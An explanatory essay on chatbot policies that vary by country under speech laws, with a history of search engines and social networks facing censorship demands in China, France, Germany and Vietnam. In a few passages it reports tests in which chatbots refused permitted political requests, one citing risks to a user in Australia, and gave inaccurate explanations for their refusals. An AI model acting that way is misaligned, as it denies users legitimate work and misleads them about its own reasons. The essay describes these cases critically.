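# Chatbot rules that differ by country when speech laws conflict with users' interests

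## Chatbot rules that change by country, and the standards for judging them

A country-specific policy is a rule that changes what an online service shows or says according to the user's country. Search engines and social networks have used such policies for about two decades. Chatbot companies must now consider them too, because many states have speech laws, which punish or restrict expression. One common kind bans insults to the ruler, and another, the false-news law, forbids publishing rumours or information that the state regards as untrue. When a speech law forbids something that a user has good reason to ask for, the company must decide whether to change the chatbot's responses, for which users, and whether to tell them.

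Suppose two users, one in Riyadh and one in Sydney, each tell a chatbot that there is a protest in Saudi Arabia and ask for a flyer criticising the crown prince. The request follows a template from *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a test of ten language models by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. The provider could write the same flyer for both users. It could write the flyer for the Sydney user and send the Riyadh user a refusal (a response that declines or avoids the task), with or without naming the law behind it. It could also send the Riyadh user a flyer too bland to criticise anyone.

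It could also refuse both users. The refusal would then depend on the country in the question rather than the user's country, so it would not strictly be a country-specific policy. It would in effect apply Saudi law in Australia. The Oversight Board sent all its requests from an Australian internet address, so its results concern this kind of spillover, not the treatment of users in Riyadh.

### Where a country rule can enter

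A chatbot runs on a foundation model, a general AI model that companies use to build chatbots and other products. Developers shape the chatbot's output at several layers, and they can add a country-specific rule at any of them. The layers differ in how well they limit a rule to one country and in how much of the rule users can see.

Training data is the deepest layer at which information can be restricted. If a developer filters out reporting on a ruler's prisons before training, the model lacks that knowledge for everyone, because providers normally run one model for users worldwide. No later setting can restore it for users in Sydney. Users can't tell from a thin response whether the facts were scarce or a developer removed them. The gap may also be unintentional, since a state that jails its critics may leave less criticism on the web for a model to learn from. The Oversight Board names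 latent bias in training data and deliberate restriction as possible causes of the refusals it recorded, but could not tell which was responsible.

Post-training, the further training that shapes how a finished base model behaves, allows a little more selectivity. A developer could train the model to refuse the flyer only when the conversation places the user in Saudi Arabia, but the model may then avoid criticising Mohammed bin Salman everywhere. Users see the refusal but not its cause. In the Oversight Board's test, some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders such as bin Salman, then wrote the flyer about Donald Trump or Charles III. Such explanations are unreliable, as the Board stresses. Proper notice, which tells users that the provider withheld something and why, therefore has to be based on the provider's knowledge of its own rules, not on the model's explanation.

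A provider can confine training-level differences to one country by running a different model there, as Apple is doing in China. Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, had been out elsewhere for nearly two years when Alibaba's models were cleared for use in it in October 2026, according to Tate (2026), in *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China*. Euronews' *Apple begins AI trial in China, powered by Alibaba* (2026) reported on 4 November that a trial using those models had begun. TechNode's *Apple reportedly plans December China launch for Apple Intelligence using Alibaba models* (2026) summarised a Bloomberg report that a launch was planned for December. Customers can find out that the model is different, but it is no easier than before for them to find out what it leaves out.

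A provider can very easily vary the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Its software can add a paragraph on Saudi law to each request that seems to come from Saudi Arabia. If the model follows the instructions, the rule is about as precise as the provider's knowledge of users' locations. Users do not normally see the text, so they have to rely on the provider's promises. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public statement of how its models should behave, commits the company to transparency when it significantly adapts behaviour "via system messages or due to local laws". OpenAI has also promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. Under the Model Spec, localization, the adaptation of a chatbot to a country's language, laws and culture, must not override the document's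 firmer principles "except as it relates to legal compliance". That exception covers compliance with speech laws. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) added a promise to flag legally required omissions in each response.

Filters are separate programs that check the user's message before it reaches the model, or the response before it reaches the user. A provider can switch one on for a single country to withhold content there while leaving it available elsewhere, which is called geo-blocking. Each way of accessing the model needs its own filter. A recent case involved the chatbot Grok and sexualised images of real people, not politics. In January 2026 the social network X announced that it would geoblock such images in Grok "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", as quoted by DW. *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach,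 2026) reports that the next morning the Associated Press still found the image-editing tool open to free users through a button on X and on Grok's separate website and app.

Filters can make it easier to tell users that something was blocked, because they can leave a signal that the provider's software can pass on. The Oversight Board switched off the optional safety filters of the cloud services it used, so it received no refusals with a moderation code and had to rely on the text of the model's responses.

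Many chatbots also search the web before they respond. If the search index hides a page in one country, the response there will change even if the model doesn't. Such a rule can target a country as precisely as a search engine's national edition does. It is also easy to miss, because users can't see which links were left out.

Cutting off the service is the bluntest and most visible measure. A provider can leave a country, or the state can block the service, as Malaysia and Indonesia did with Grok over the images. The effect stays largely within the country, but users there also lose unrelated uses such as translation and homework help.

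### How a service infers the user's country

To apply these rules, a provider has to guess which country the user is in, unless the rule is built into the model itself. Providers usually rely on the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, which commercial databases match to countries. They can also use the phone number or payment card on the account, the country of the app store, or the device's position if the user permits it. These signals often point to different countries.

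A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through a server in another country, so the chatbot service receives that server's address instead of the user's. Someone in Riyadh can use a VPN to get the Sydney flyer, and an employee in Sydney whose company routes its traffic through the Gulf gets the Riyadh refusal. A Saudi student travelling in London may have a Saudi phone number and a British IP address, and whether the policy applies depends on which of these the provider uses. Better location data would not settle which country's rule ought to apply to the student, who may be in legal danger only after flying home.

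A user's country is even harder to identify when the user reaches the model through another company's product. That company sends its users' requests through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another, and the model's developer may learn only where the company's server is. The Oversight Board's set-up was similar, with an Australian address connected through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services to machines mostly in the United States. If the user is a customer of an Egyptian bank, the developer may have no sign that Egypt is involved. The bank knows and could apply its own rule, but the Board points out that it cannot easily override a restriction the developer has built into the model. OpenAI encourages developers who use its API to follow the Model Spec's transparency principles but does not require it.

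A provider could reduce the errors by collecting more data, such as identity documents, verified phone numbers and continuous location. But any of these records could then be subject to a government demand, which is a formal or informal request by a state to remove, change or add content or to hand over user data.

### What users have at stake

Country-specific chatbot rules can affect at least five user interests: getting information, expressing a view, avoiding prosecution, privacy, and keeping access to the service. A rule that serves one of these interests can damage another, though people debating the rules often refer to the user's interest as if there were only one.

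A sharply worded flyer helps the user in Riyadh express their views, but it may also become evidence in a prosecution. A refusal lowers that risk, but it also takes away a decision the user might have preferred to make. Sometimes a refusal protects nobody in particular. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 declined one of the Oversight Board's requests, saying, among other reasons, that such material might put individuals at risk, although the person asking was in Australia. The chatbot could instead respect the user's judgement by explaining the law and then writing the flyer. But the provider needs to know where the user is to give a useful warning, so the user loses some privacy.

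Getting information also differs from expressing a view. A person who asks what the crown prince's critics allege may have no plan to publish the answer. The legal risk is probably smaller than with a request for a flyer, and a policy that restricts both requests equally withholds a good deal of information for little extra safety.

Telling users that an answer was withheld under local law keeps them informed, but a provider that stores "withheld under Saudi law" beside an account name has begun a list of people who asked for forbidden things. The provider can give the notice without keeping the list, and for users in Riyadh, that choice may matter more than how the notice is worded.

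The interest in access is the most awkward of the five, because it mostly belongs to people other than the user whose question the law restricts. If a provider ignores a speech law and the state blocks the chatbot, the would-be protester loses little more than if the chatbot had refused to answer. Users who never asked a political question lose more. A provider should count their loss, but a state can exploit this reasoning by threatening a block, and the threat grows stronger as people rely on the chatbot for more of their ordinary work.

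### Article 19 and the three-part test

Most of the literature uses Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, to judge which restrictions are acceptable, since a list of interests does not show this. The article's first paragraph protects the right to hold opinions, without exception. The second protects expression, including the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds "regardless of frontiers". A chatbot user seeks and receives information by asking about a ruler, and imparts it by handing out the flyer.

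The third paragraph permits restrictions that meet the conditions lawyers call the three-part test. The authoritative interpretation is *General comment No. 34* (2011) by the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty.

1. The restriction must be set out in law. The law must be public and precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it, and it may not give officials unfettered discretion.
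2. It must serve a legitimate aim from a closed list: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
3. It must be necessary and proportionate. It has to be capable of achieving its protective purpose, be the least intrusive means of doing so, and be in proportion to the interest at stake. The state has to show "a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat".

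A ban on insulting the ruler may meet the second condition, since reputation is one of the listed grounds, but it fails the necessity condition. In the Committee's view, heads of state are legitimately open to criticism and opposition, and insult alone does not justify a penalty. The Committee specifically names lese-majesty laws as a concern.

False rumours can do harm, and protecting public order is a legitimate aim for a false-news law. But many such laws will be hard to defend as precise enough, and the state must still connect the particular statement to a particular threat. The UN Human Rights Committee also rejects any general ban on erroneous opinions or wrong interpretations of past events, and advises states to avoid punishing untrue statements about public figures published in error but without malice. A narrow law against knowingly false evacuation orders, for example, could meet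 these standards, as could a restriction on a flyer that called for an attack on the palace.

The Committee extended the test to websites and search engines. Restrictions there should generally target specific content, and a state may not ban a site or system merely because it might be critical of the government. The 2011 comment does not mention chatbots, but Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*, from October 2025, applies the test to them. The initiative, which brings companies and other groups together on free expression and privacy, argues that vague rules lead intermediaries to censor too much for fear of liability. It adds that informal pressure has particular trouble meeting the requirement of legality; a phone call from a ministry, for example, gives users no written rule to guide their conduct.

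Of the three Arab states whose laws matter most here, only Egypt is a party to the Covenant, which it ratified in 1982. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have neither signed nor ratified it, according to Gulf Research Center's *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR)*. That table is undated and out of date on Oman, which ratified in December 2025 according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes One Hundred and Forty-Fifth Session* (2026), which puts the total at 175 parties. University of Minnesota's *Ratification of International Human Rights Treaties*, archived in 2023, gives the same status for the Emirates. At its latest UN review, Saudi Arabia only "noted" recommendations to ratify the Covenant, though it accepted some concerning other treaties, according to ESOHR's *International access will be needed to follow up on mixed Saudi response*. A Saudi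 or Emirati speech law can therefore fail the three-part test without breaching any duty the state took on under the Covenant.

### Principle 23 and its limits

The standard for companies does not depend on whether a country has ratified the Covenant. Under the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should respect internationally recognised rights wherever they operate, whatever the local state is willing to do. Those rights include the ones in the Covenant. Under Principle 23, companies should comply with all applicable laws and respect human rights, and when the two conflict, they should "seek ways to honour the principles of internationally recognized human rights". According to the official commentary, they should do this as far as possible in the circumstances and be able to demonstrate their efforts.

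Neither Article 19 nor Principle 23 legally binds companies. The Covenant places duties on states. The Guiding Principles describe expected conduct, which their commentary distinguishes from legal liability, and the UN's interpretive guide, *The corporate responsibility to respect human rights* (2011), confirms that they are not in themselves legally binding. A Saudi court can enforce the Anti-Cyber Crime Law against a person or a company, but no court enforces Principle 23. A company may still be liable under national law for its part in an abuse. Principles 17 and 19 are relevant to this question of complicity, which means responsibility for knowingly contributing to a wrong committed mainly by someone else.

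Under Principle 23, companies should look for a better option than full compliance with a speech law, but they have no general licence to break the law. A company can still read the duty to comply with all applicable laws as permission to do whatever a speech law requires, and a critic can read the duty to honour rights as an instruction to disobey, though the text supports neither reading well. The British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL) lists possible options: complying in a different way, challenging the law in court, delaying, "responsible non-compliance", and leaving the country.

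The Oversight Board reads Principle 23 as applying to model companies when governments make demands that conflict with human rights law. It wants these companies to publish their policies for handling such demands and to disclose how they responded, much as social networks do in transparency reports, which count government demands and the company's responses. It also wants users to be told whenever law or government pressure has shaped a chatbot's answer, with the jurisdiction and the restriction named. The user in Riyadh would then at least know that the flyer was missing because of Saudi law, not because the chatbot was unable to make it.

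## Search engines in China: Yahoo, Google and Microsoft

American search companies faced this conflict in China in the early 2000s. Yahoo gave the authorities account data that helped convict some of its users. Google ran a filtered search engine for four years and then stopped filtering. Microsoft took down a journalist's blog worldwide, wrote new rules for such removals, and later ran a heavily filtered version of its search engine, Bing. Executives from all three companies explained their reasoning at a US House of Representatives hearing in 2006. Yahoo had to return in 2007 because part of its testimony had been false.

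### Yahoo and the demand for account data

Yahoo entered China in 1998 and decided in 2002 to share user information with Chinese law enforcement, according to *Inside the decades-long fight over Yahoo's misdeeds in China*, an MIT Technology Review investigation reprinted by Chinese Human Rights Defenders. That September the police arrested Wang Xiaoning, who had used a Yahoo email group to call for the end of one-party rule, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. Newswatch's *US* (2007) lists two more users, Li Zhi and Jiang Lijun, who were sentenced to eight and four years in verdicts that also mentioned Yahoo's cooperation.

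The best-known case is that of the journalist Shi Tao. In 2004 the Chinese government sent the press instructions about the fifteenth anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre, and Shi forwarded them from a Yahoo account to a pro-democracy group overseas. The Beijing State Security Bureau demanded the account's details from Yahoo's Beijing office, which supplied them. In April 2005 a court sentenced Shi to ten years in prison.

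Yahoo's general counsel, Michael Callahan, defended the company at the first hearing, in February 2006. According to the transcript, the House Committee on International Relations' *The Internet in China* (2006), Callahan said that the Beijing office accepted only written demands that carried an agency's seal and came from an official whose authority it had checked. He said that Yahoo had not known whom the police were investigating or why. He also did not think it right for someone in California to order a Chinese employee to disobey, since the employee could be prosecuted. When the chairman asked how many demands Yahoo had received, Callahan replied that Chinese law prohibited disclosing those records, a prohibition that would also have applied to a transparency report.

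Callahan's claim about the investigation was wrong. The bureau had written in its demand that the case concerned "suspected illegal provision of state secrets to foreign entities". Tom Lantos, who chaired the second hearing in November 2007, said Chinese authorities commonly used the phrase "state secrets" to build false cases against dissidents. According to the transcript, the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Yahoo! Inc.'s Provision of False Information to Congress* (2008), Yahoo's lawyers in China and a member of the team that prepared Callahan to testify each had a copy of the demand. Yahoo had not hired a translator to check it. Callahan learned of the error months after testifying and did not correct the record. Lantos did not accuse him of perjury, and Callahan attributed the false statement to a lack of information. Jerry Yang, Yahoo's chief executive, apologised to Shi's mother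 and Wang's wife, who were sitting behind him.

The families had already sued Yahoo in California in April 2007. JURIST's *Yahoo! settles lawsuit brought by China journalists for abetting torture* (2007) reports that their complaint relied on the Torture Victim Protection Act and the Alien Tort Statute, American laws under which victims can seek damages for certain abuses committed abroad. Three days after the second hearing, Yahoo signed an outline settlement. It paid $3.2 million to each family and put $17.3 million into a fund, mainly to help imprisoned Chinese dissidents. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether Yahoo was liable for what happened to the two men.

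The fund led to a second lawsuit in 2017, in which a group of dissidents alleged that only $700,000 of the $17.3 million had reached people like them (Fortune, 2017). In *Depu et al v. Oath Holdings, Inc. et al*, a ruling on one part of the case, Judge Moss (2022) found that the 2007 agreement had created a charitable trust. The parties settled in 2025 for $5.425 million, with at least $3 million going to a new fund, according to Slashdot's *Yahoo Will Give Millions To a Settlement Fund For Chinese Dissidents*.

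Yahoo checked that each demand was genuine and came from the right agency. These checks could not protect a user from an abusive prosecution, because a genuine demand under a repressive law passed them all. Yahoo's decision to keep the data where a Chinese agency could order a local employee to produce it mattered more. Microsoft stored its customers' information in the United States, so Chinese requests had to go through a legal assistance treaty and the US Department of Justice. Microsoft also told the committee that it required the suspected conduct to be a crime in both countries. Advocating multiparty democracy is not a crime in the United States, so a request for Wang's data should have failed that test.

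Selling the business did not solve the problem either. In 2005 Yahoo exchanged its Chinese operation for about 40 per cent of Alibaba, a Chinese company, and could then only encourage Alibaba to follow the old procedure. A chatbot provider must also choose where to store conversations and whom to trust with them. These conversations may reveal more than search terms, since people often tell a chatbot why they are asking.

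### How google.cn worked

Google had offered a Chinese-language version of google.com from servers outside China since 2000. It did not censor this service, but Chinese internet providers did. *Testimony of Google Inc* (Schrage, 2006), the company's written evidence to the first hearing, reports measurements showing that google.com was unavailable to users in China about 10 per cent of the time, its image search about half the time, and Google News almost all the time. Google's pages took more than seven times as long to load as those of Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine. Baidu's share of the market rose from 2.5 per cent in 2003 to 46 per cent in 2005, while Google's fell below 30 per cent.

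Google concluded that only servers inside China would fix this. It needed a licence to run them, and the licence required it to remove links to content that was illegal in China. It launched google.cn on those terms in January 2006.

Google then had to work out what to remove. The government would not supply a list, according to a New York Times Magazine article quoted in Global Voices' *China* (2006). Google's engineers set up a computer inside China and programmed it to try foreign websites. If the national firewall blocked a site, they added it to Google's blacklist. Elliot Schrage, the Google vice president who testified, described much the same method to the committee, though he said he was simplifying.

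In other countries, Google removed a link from the national version of its search engine after receiving a court order or legal notice. On google.cn, it removed sites that China's firewall blocked, without being able to see why they were blocked. Neither Google nor the owner of a missing site had an order to read or contest. This raises a difficulty already at the first condition of the three-part test, that a restriction be set out in law. Chinese law required filtering in general, but Google inferred from the firewall which sites the law was supposed to cover.

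Evidence submitted to the hearing shows that google.cn withheld information from users. Human Rights in China, an advocacy group, was among Google's top three search results before the launch but did not appear on google.cn at all. An image search for the Dalai Lama on google.cn returned 161 pictures, compared with 2,030 on the unfiltered service. Only one of the 161 showed the current Dalai Lama, and it was taken before his exile in 1959. The committee chairman, Christopher Smith, searched google.cn for Manfred Nowak, a UN expert who had just published a severe report on torture in China, and was led to a People's Daily article about Nowak's wish to visit Guantánamo.

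As safeguards, Google told users of the service when it had removed results, kept the unfiltered Chinese-language google.com running, and kept Gmail and its blogging service, Blogger, off Chinese servers. Schrage told the committee that Google did not want to possess data that could lead to a case like Shi's and was "not going to have it".

Google argued that a fast, filtered service would give Chinese users more information than a slow one that the state was already filtering. Schrage also acknowledged a commercial motive. The company estimated that filtering would affect the results of fewer than 2 per cent of searches. That figure can mislead, because a search for the weather counts as much as a search for a massacre. In a market with a hundred million searches a day, 2 per cent would also mean up to two million censored searches.

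### What the notice achieved

The notice on google.cn read "some of the search results are not displayed" and referred to local law and regulation, according to the Internet Governance Project, an academic group. It did not identify the missing links, the authority that objected to them or the law that applied. Searches for some sensitive keywords returned no results.

Even so, the notice was worth having, because a page of smiling tourists in Tiananmen Square is more misleading without a warning. Google also kept the unfiltered version, so anyone who could reach both versions could compare them, as Smith did at the hearing. Schrage said he was proud that Google made this comparison easy. The notice may also have changed how other search engines in China operated. In January 2010, Index on Censorship, a free-expression organisation, credited it with a direct effect on them, though this was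 an informed judgement rather than a measurement.

Google made the larger claim that such notices allowed users to "hold their legal systems accountable". This is plausible in France, where a user can complain to a newspaper or a member of parliament about a court's order. But in China, a user who objected publicly took the kind of risk that had put Shi and Wang in prison.

Users also could not tell from the notice when a site had only dropped in the rankings. Google censored considerably less than its rivals, according to research by Nart Villeneuve described in OpenNet Initiative's *Corporate Social Responsibility*. But its ranking method gave extra weight to local, authorised content, so a censored site was much less likely to appear in the results.

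Villeneuve also compared the companies with each other in 2008, as a researcher at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies digital censorship. He found, according to Forbes (2008), that Google sometimes removed the BBC but not Voice of America, that Yahoo did the reverse, and that Microsoft removed entries from Chinese Wikipedia that even Baidu displayed. Because the overlap was small, he inferred that each company was choosing for itself exactly what to censor, though perhaps with some official guidance. The companies might therefore have been removing more than Chinese law demanded, according to a Technology Review article quoted in China in the News' *Report zur Selbstzensur von Suchmaschinen in China* (2008).

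Chinese users were probably better off with google.cn for most everyday searches, if Google's own measurements of speed and reliability are right. It is less clear whether they were better off when searching for political subjects. The firewall already blocked most of the sites that Google removed, so users mainly lost the knowledge that those sites existed. That knowledge was useful to people who had software for getting past the firewall. Such software helped Human Rights in China's Chinese-language newsletter get more than 160,000 visits in January 2006, six times as many as eighteen months earlier.

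Smith argued that a half-truth could be worse than no information, and Schrage conceded that he had no answer. The available figures measure page speeds, market shares and missing links, but not what people came to believe, so they cannot be used to test Smith's argument. Google's case for entering China was reasonable given the evidence it had, but nobody at the hearing could show that the users who most needed uncensored information had benefited.

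### Google's exit and Dragonfly

In January 2010 Google announced in *A new approach to China* (2010) that it was no longer willing to censor google.cn. It cited an attack from China on its systems the month before, which it believed was mainly aimed at the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. The attackers reached two accounts and saw subject lines and account details, but not the content of emails. Separately, outsiders had been routinely reading the accounts of dozens of activists in China, the United States and Europe, probably after stealing their passwords. Google also cited attempts over the previous year to further restrict speech on the web.

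Keeping Gmail off Chinese servers had protected its users from an order served on a Beijing office, but not from intruders. When Google opened google.cn, it had promised to reconsider the whole arrangement if conditions worsened, and it treated the attack as grounds to do so.

Talks with the government failed because self-censorship was, in Google's words, a "non-negotiable legal requirement". On 22 March the company began redirecting google.cn to its Hong Kong site, which offered uncensored results in the simplified characters used on the mainland. China soon began blocking results from that site and accused Google of breaking a written promise, according to JURIST's *Google stops censoring China search results after legal dispute* (2010). In June officials threatened not to renew Google's licence. Index on Censorship's *Google adopt "new approach" in Chinese censorship battle* (2010) reports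 that the company replaced the automatic redirect with a page linking to the Hong Kong site.

When Google left, it stopped filtering results, but mainland users still had no reliable access to what it had filtered. Google had argued in 2006 that withdrawing would leave people with local search engines less committed to open information, and in March 2010 it acknowledged that China could block its services at any time.

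Eight years later, Google was planning to return to China with a search engine called Dragonfly, which The Intercept, an investigative news site, revealed in August 2018. Cox, a reporter for Vice, writes that it would have complied with Chinese law and that it was widely criticized. Citing leaked documents, The Intercept reported that the app would remove sites blocked by the firewall and warn users that results might be missing. In that respect Dragonfly resembled google.cn. But The Intercept later reported that a prototype linked searches to users' phone numbers. Google had designed google.cn to avoid holding sensitive personal data in China, and linking searches to phone numbers would have removed much of that protection.

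About 1,400 employees signed an internal letter that August, complaining that they lacked the information to make ethical decisions about their work. In November a group of employees publicly called on Google to cancel the project. A Google executive told a US Senate committee in July 2019 that the company had ended the project. The staff had an advantage over outside critics because they could object to a product before any user depended on it.

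### Microsoft's blog removal and Bing

On 30 December 2005 Microsoft shut down the blog of Zhao Jing, a journalist who wrote as Michael Anti on its MSN Spaces service. Zhao had tried to organise a walkout at the Beijing News after its editor lost his job. The Chinese government had asked for the removal, and according to Smith the request was informal. Microsoft made the blog unavailable everywhere, including in the United States.

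Jack Krumholtz, a Microsoft lawyer, told the 2006 hearing that the company regretted the removal and had adopted three rules for MSN Spaces:

1. It would remove a blog's content only after a legally binding notice from a government, or if the content broke MSN's terms of use.
2. It would block the content only in the country that issued the order.
3. It would tell users there that a government restriction was the reason.

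The second rule is an early commitment to geo-blocking, for which Microsoft had to add a new technical capability. Together, the second and third rules kept posts blocked in China under Chinese law available to foreign readers and gave Chinese readers at least a partial explanation. The first rule is weakened by MSN's terms of use, which prohibited uses that violated local law. Microsoft could therefore, in principle, remove a post that broke a speech law as a breach of its own terms, without a government notice. Krumholtz said that most removals already happened under those terms, though he gave racism and pornography as the typical grounds. He also told the committee that Microsoft usually had 24 hours or less to respond to a Chinese order and knew of no appeal process.

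Bing later failed to keep Chinese restrictions inside China. In 2022 Citizen Lab reported that the search engine withheld autofill suggestions, which appear as a person types, for politically sensitive Chinese names. Windows Central's *Microsoft Bing accused of censoring searches for Chinese politicians* notes that this happened in the United States and Canada as well as in China. Bing also withheld suggestions for people named Dick, apparently because of a crude filter for sexual words, but Citizen Lab's statistical analysis ruled out chance as an explanation for the Chinese political names. A user in Toronto could still run the search, so the harm was smaller than the loss of a whole blog, but it was harder to notice because few people look for missing suggestions.

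Restrictions were much heavier inside China. In Citizen Lab's *Missing Links* (2023), Knockel and colleagues identified more than 60,000 rules that eight search platforms used to censor results partly or totally. Baidu had more rules than Bing, but the researchers found that Bing's political rules were broader and affected more search results, and that Bing restricted results from more websites on average. The number of rules is a poor guide to the amount of censorship, because one rule against every search containing a leader's name can remove more results than a hundred rules against exact phrases. Microsoft told Fox News that it had not yet fully analysed the findings and would contact Citizen Lab.

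A year later Chiu (2024), in *Microsoft Bing's censorship in China is even "more extreme" than Chinese companies'*, reported on another Citizen Lab study, this one of translation services. It found that Bing's translator in China produced nothing if the text mentioned President Xi Jinping, and that it censored more than Baidu's and Tencent's translators. Rest of World, which published the article, reported that Microsoft was maintaining this heavy censorship as of June 2024 despite growing scrutiny from US lawmakers.

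These results weaken one argument for staying in a censored market, that a foreign company will show users more information than its local rivals do. Google apparently did so in 2008, but by 2023 Bing was showing less than Baidu on political subjects, at least by Citizen Lab's measures. This may be because a foreign company has weaker ties to officials and so censors more to be safe, but the measurements cannot establish the motive.

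### The Global Network Initiative

By the time of the Yahoo hearing in 2007, several internet companies were already negotiating a common code with human rights groups, academics and investors. Yang told the committee that the participants wanted rules for dealing with laws that interfere with human rights, and a way to hold companies to those rules. The negotiations led to the Global Network Initiative, which began in October 2008 with Google, Microsoft and Yahoo as its founding companies.

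Under the Global Network Initiative's Principles, members should respect and protect users' freedom of expression and privacy when a government demand conflicts with international human rights standards. The Principles do not require members to disobey local law or leave a country. Under the Implementation Guidelines, members should ask for demands in writing, with the legal basis and the name of the responsible official, and interpret them narrowly. If a demand seems too broad or unlawful, they should seek clarification or changes, and in suitable cases challenge it in court. They should also assess the human rights risks of collecting and storing personal data in a country. When they block content, they should tell users clearly why and on whose authority.

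Several of these steps would have changed the Chinese cases. Microsoft would have needed more than an informal request to remove Zhao's blog. Google.cn's notice would have had to name an authority, which would have been difficult because Google had taken its blocklist from the firewall. Requiring paperwork would have done little for Shi, since Yahoo already insisted on a written, sealed order. Assessing where to store data might have protected him if Yahoo had done it before opening email accounts in China.

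Members also agree to independent assessments of their conduct. Citizen Lab's director, Ron Deibert, announced an outside project to examine whether the companies were following their own principles, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Tech giants to be rated on human rights*. Citizen Lab's later tests of Bing showed the value of such checks by revealing how much Microsoft, a founding member, filtered results under rules that users could not inspect.

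## Blocking content in one country only: auctions and social networks

Microsoft promised geo-blocking for its blogs in 2006, and geo-blocking has since become the usual compromise when a national law conflicts with a worldwide service. It works only if the company knows roughly where its users are. In 2000, a Paris court examined whether a company could know this, in a case about Nazi memorabilia.

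### Yahoo's auctions and the 70 per cent estimate

People used Yahoo's American site to auction Nazi objects. The French penal code made it an offence to display such objects in France. Two French groups, the anti-racism league LICRA and the Union of Jewish Students, sued Yahoo. On 22 May 2000 the judge, Jean-Jacques Gomez, ordered the company to make the auctions impossible to reach from France. Yahoo replied that the auctions were aimed at Americans, that the First Amendment to the US Constitution ruled out enforcing such an order there, and that no technology would let it comply fully. Gomez appointed three experts to check the technical claim.

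The County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000) sets out an estimate that Yahoo could locate roughly 70 per cent of French users from their IP addresses alone. The French association of internet providers reported that about 79 per cent of its members' connections used IP addresses recognisable as French. Its members served 87 per cent of home users, and multiplying the two figures gives the estimate. Most of the remaining users connected through international providers or company networks. AOL's French customers, for example, appeared to be in Virginia. A few users hid their addresses on purpose.

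Two of the experts thought Yahoo could identify almost 90 per cent by asking users with ambiguous addresses to declare their nationality. This would require about two in three of the people it could not place to answer truthfully. The third expert, Vinton Cerf, who had helped design the internet's basic protocols, was doubtful. He wrote that users could lie and many would resent the question. He also wondered why a French court order should require people all over the world to answer it.

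Gomez accepted the estimates, in effect ruling that a filter could satisfy the law even if one French user in ten got past it. He noted that Yahoo already showed French-language advertisements to visitors from France, so it had little basis for calling the method useless. He also suggested checking delivery addresses to catch French buyers the filter missed. On 20 November he gave Yahoo three months to comply, with a penalty of 100,000 francs for each day of delay after that.

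The experts endorsed a blocking method only for the auctions. Sellers there usually put the word "Nazi" in their descriptions, so software could find the listings. The order also covered any other site that might be construed as an apology for Nazism, but the experts proposed no method for those sites because nobody had specified the complaint about them precisely enough.

The experts had shown that geo-blocking was feasible, but Yahoo changed its rules for everyone. In early 2001 it banned all Yahoo.com auctions of items that could promote hateful and violent groups. Yahoo maintained that the ban had nothing to do with the French orders, according to *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme et l'Antisemitisme* (2006), the Ninth Circuit's appeal ruling in Yahoo's American suit against the two French groups. A lower court had held that the First Amendment barred enforcement of the orders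 in the United States, but the appeal judges dismissed the suit without settling that question. By then the French court had not imposed a penalty, although copies of *Mein Kampf* had remained on sale after the ban.

### Twitter's withheld posts

Until January 2012 Twitter, now called X, could respect a national law only by removing a post worldwide. It then introduced a tool for withholding posts and accounts in one country. Twitter (2012) gave the French and German bans on pro-Nazi content as examples of the laws it had in mind. Twitter's *Country Withheld Content*, a help page, describes the process:

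1. An authorised body sends a valid request that identifies particular content.
2. Twitter tries to email the author, unless the law forbids it, naming the content and the origin of the request. The author can leave the post up, challenge the request or delete the post.
3. Twitter withholds the post from users whose IP addresses place them in that country. They get a grey box reading "Tweet withheld", while everyone else can still read the post.
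4. Twitter sends the request to Chilling Effects, a public archive of removal demands.

Users learned more from this than from the notice on google.cn. The grey box appeared exactly where the missing post had been, so readers knew that a specific post was gone and could look for it through a VPN. The post's author learned who had complained and could go to court.

Twitter first used the tool on 18 October 2012, against Besseres Hannover, a neo-Nazi group that the German state of Lower Saxony had banned. The police had written to Twitter on 25 September asking it to enforce the ban (Rayasam, *Twitter blocks neo-Nazi group Better Hannover in Germany*, 2012). Twitter hid the account in Germany and posted a link to the police request (DW, *No more tweets for neo-Nazis*, 2012). The group said it would challenge the block in court.

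This was an easy case because the state was a democracy, its ban was public, and its prosecutors were investigating the group on suspicion of inciting racial hatred. But a government that wants to silence its critics can use the same tool just as effectively. Kirsty Hughes, then head of Index on Censorship, told Rayasam that the tool risked being "an open invitation" to democratic and authoritarian governments alike. Global Voices (2013) pointed out that if Twitter had withheld dissidents' posts this way during the Arab Spring, foreigners could have read them but people in the dissidents' own countries could not have.

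### Facebook in Vietnam

In Vietnam, the state put pressure on the whole service to get individual posts removed. Facebook kept copies of popular content on servers inside the country so that pages would load quickly. Two people at Facebook told Reuters that state-owned telecoms companies took those servers offline for about seven weeks from mid-February 2020 (carried by VOA as *Facebook Agreed to Censor Posts After Vietnam Slowed Traffic, say Sources*). The site was at times unusable, which state media attributed to maintenance on undersea cables. Human Rights Watch (2020) reports that other internet traffic also slowed, because requests to Facebook's servers abroad were overloading the international cables.

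Facebook gave in and agreed to restrict "significantly more" of the posts that Vietnam regarded as anti-state, though not to grant every request. The servers then came back online. Facebook had a commercial reason to stay, since Vietnam's digital advertising market was worth about $550 million in 2018 and Facebook and Google took most of it. But it also had 65 million users there, many of whom relied on it during the first months of the pandemic. A spokesperson argued that if Facebook refused, Vietnam would in effect block it and "all voices in Vietnam would be silenced", as quoted in Radio Free Asia's *Facebook, Google Complicit in Vietnam's Repression of Online Freedom*.

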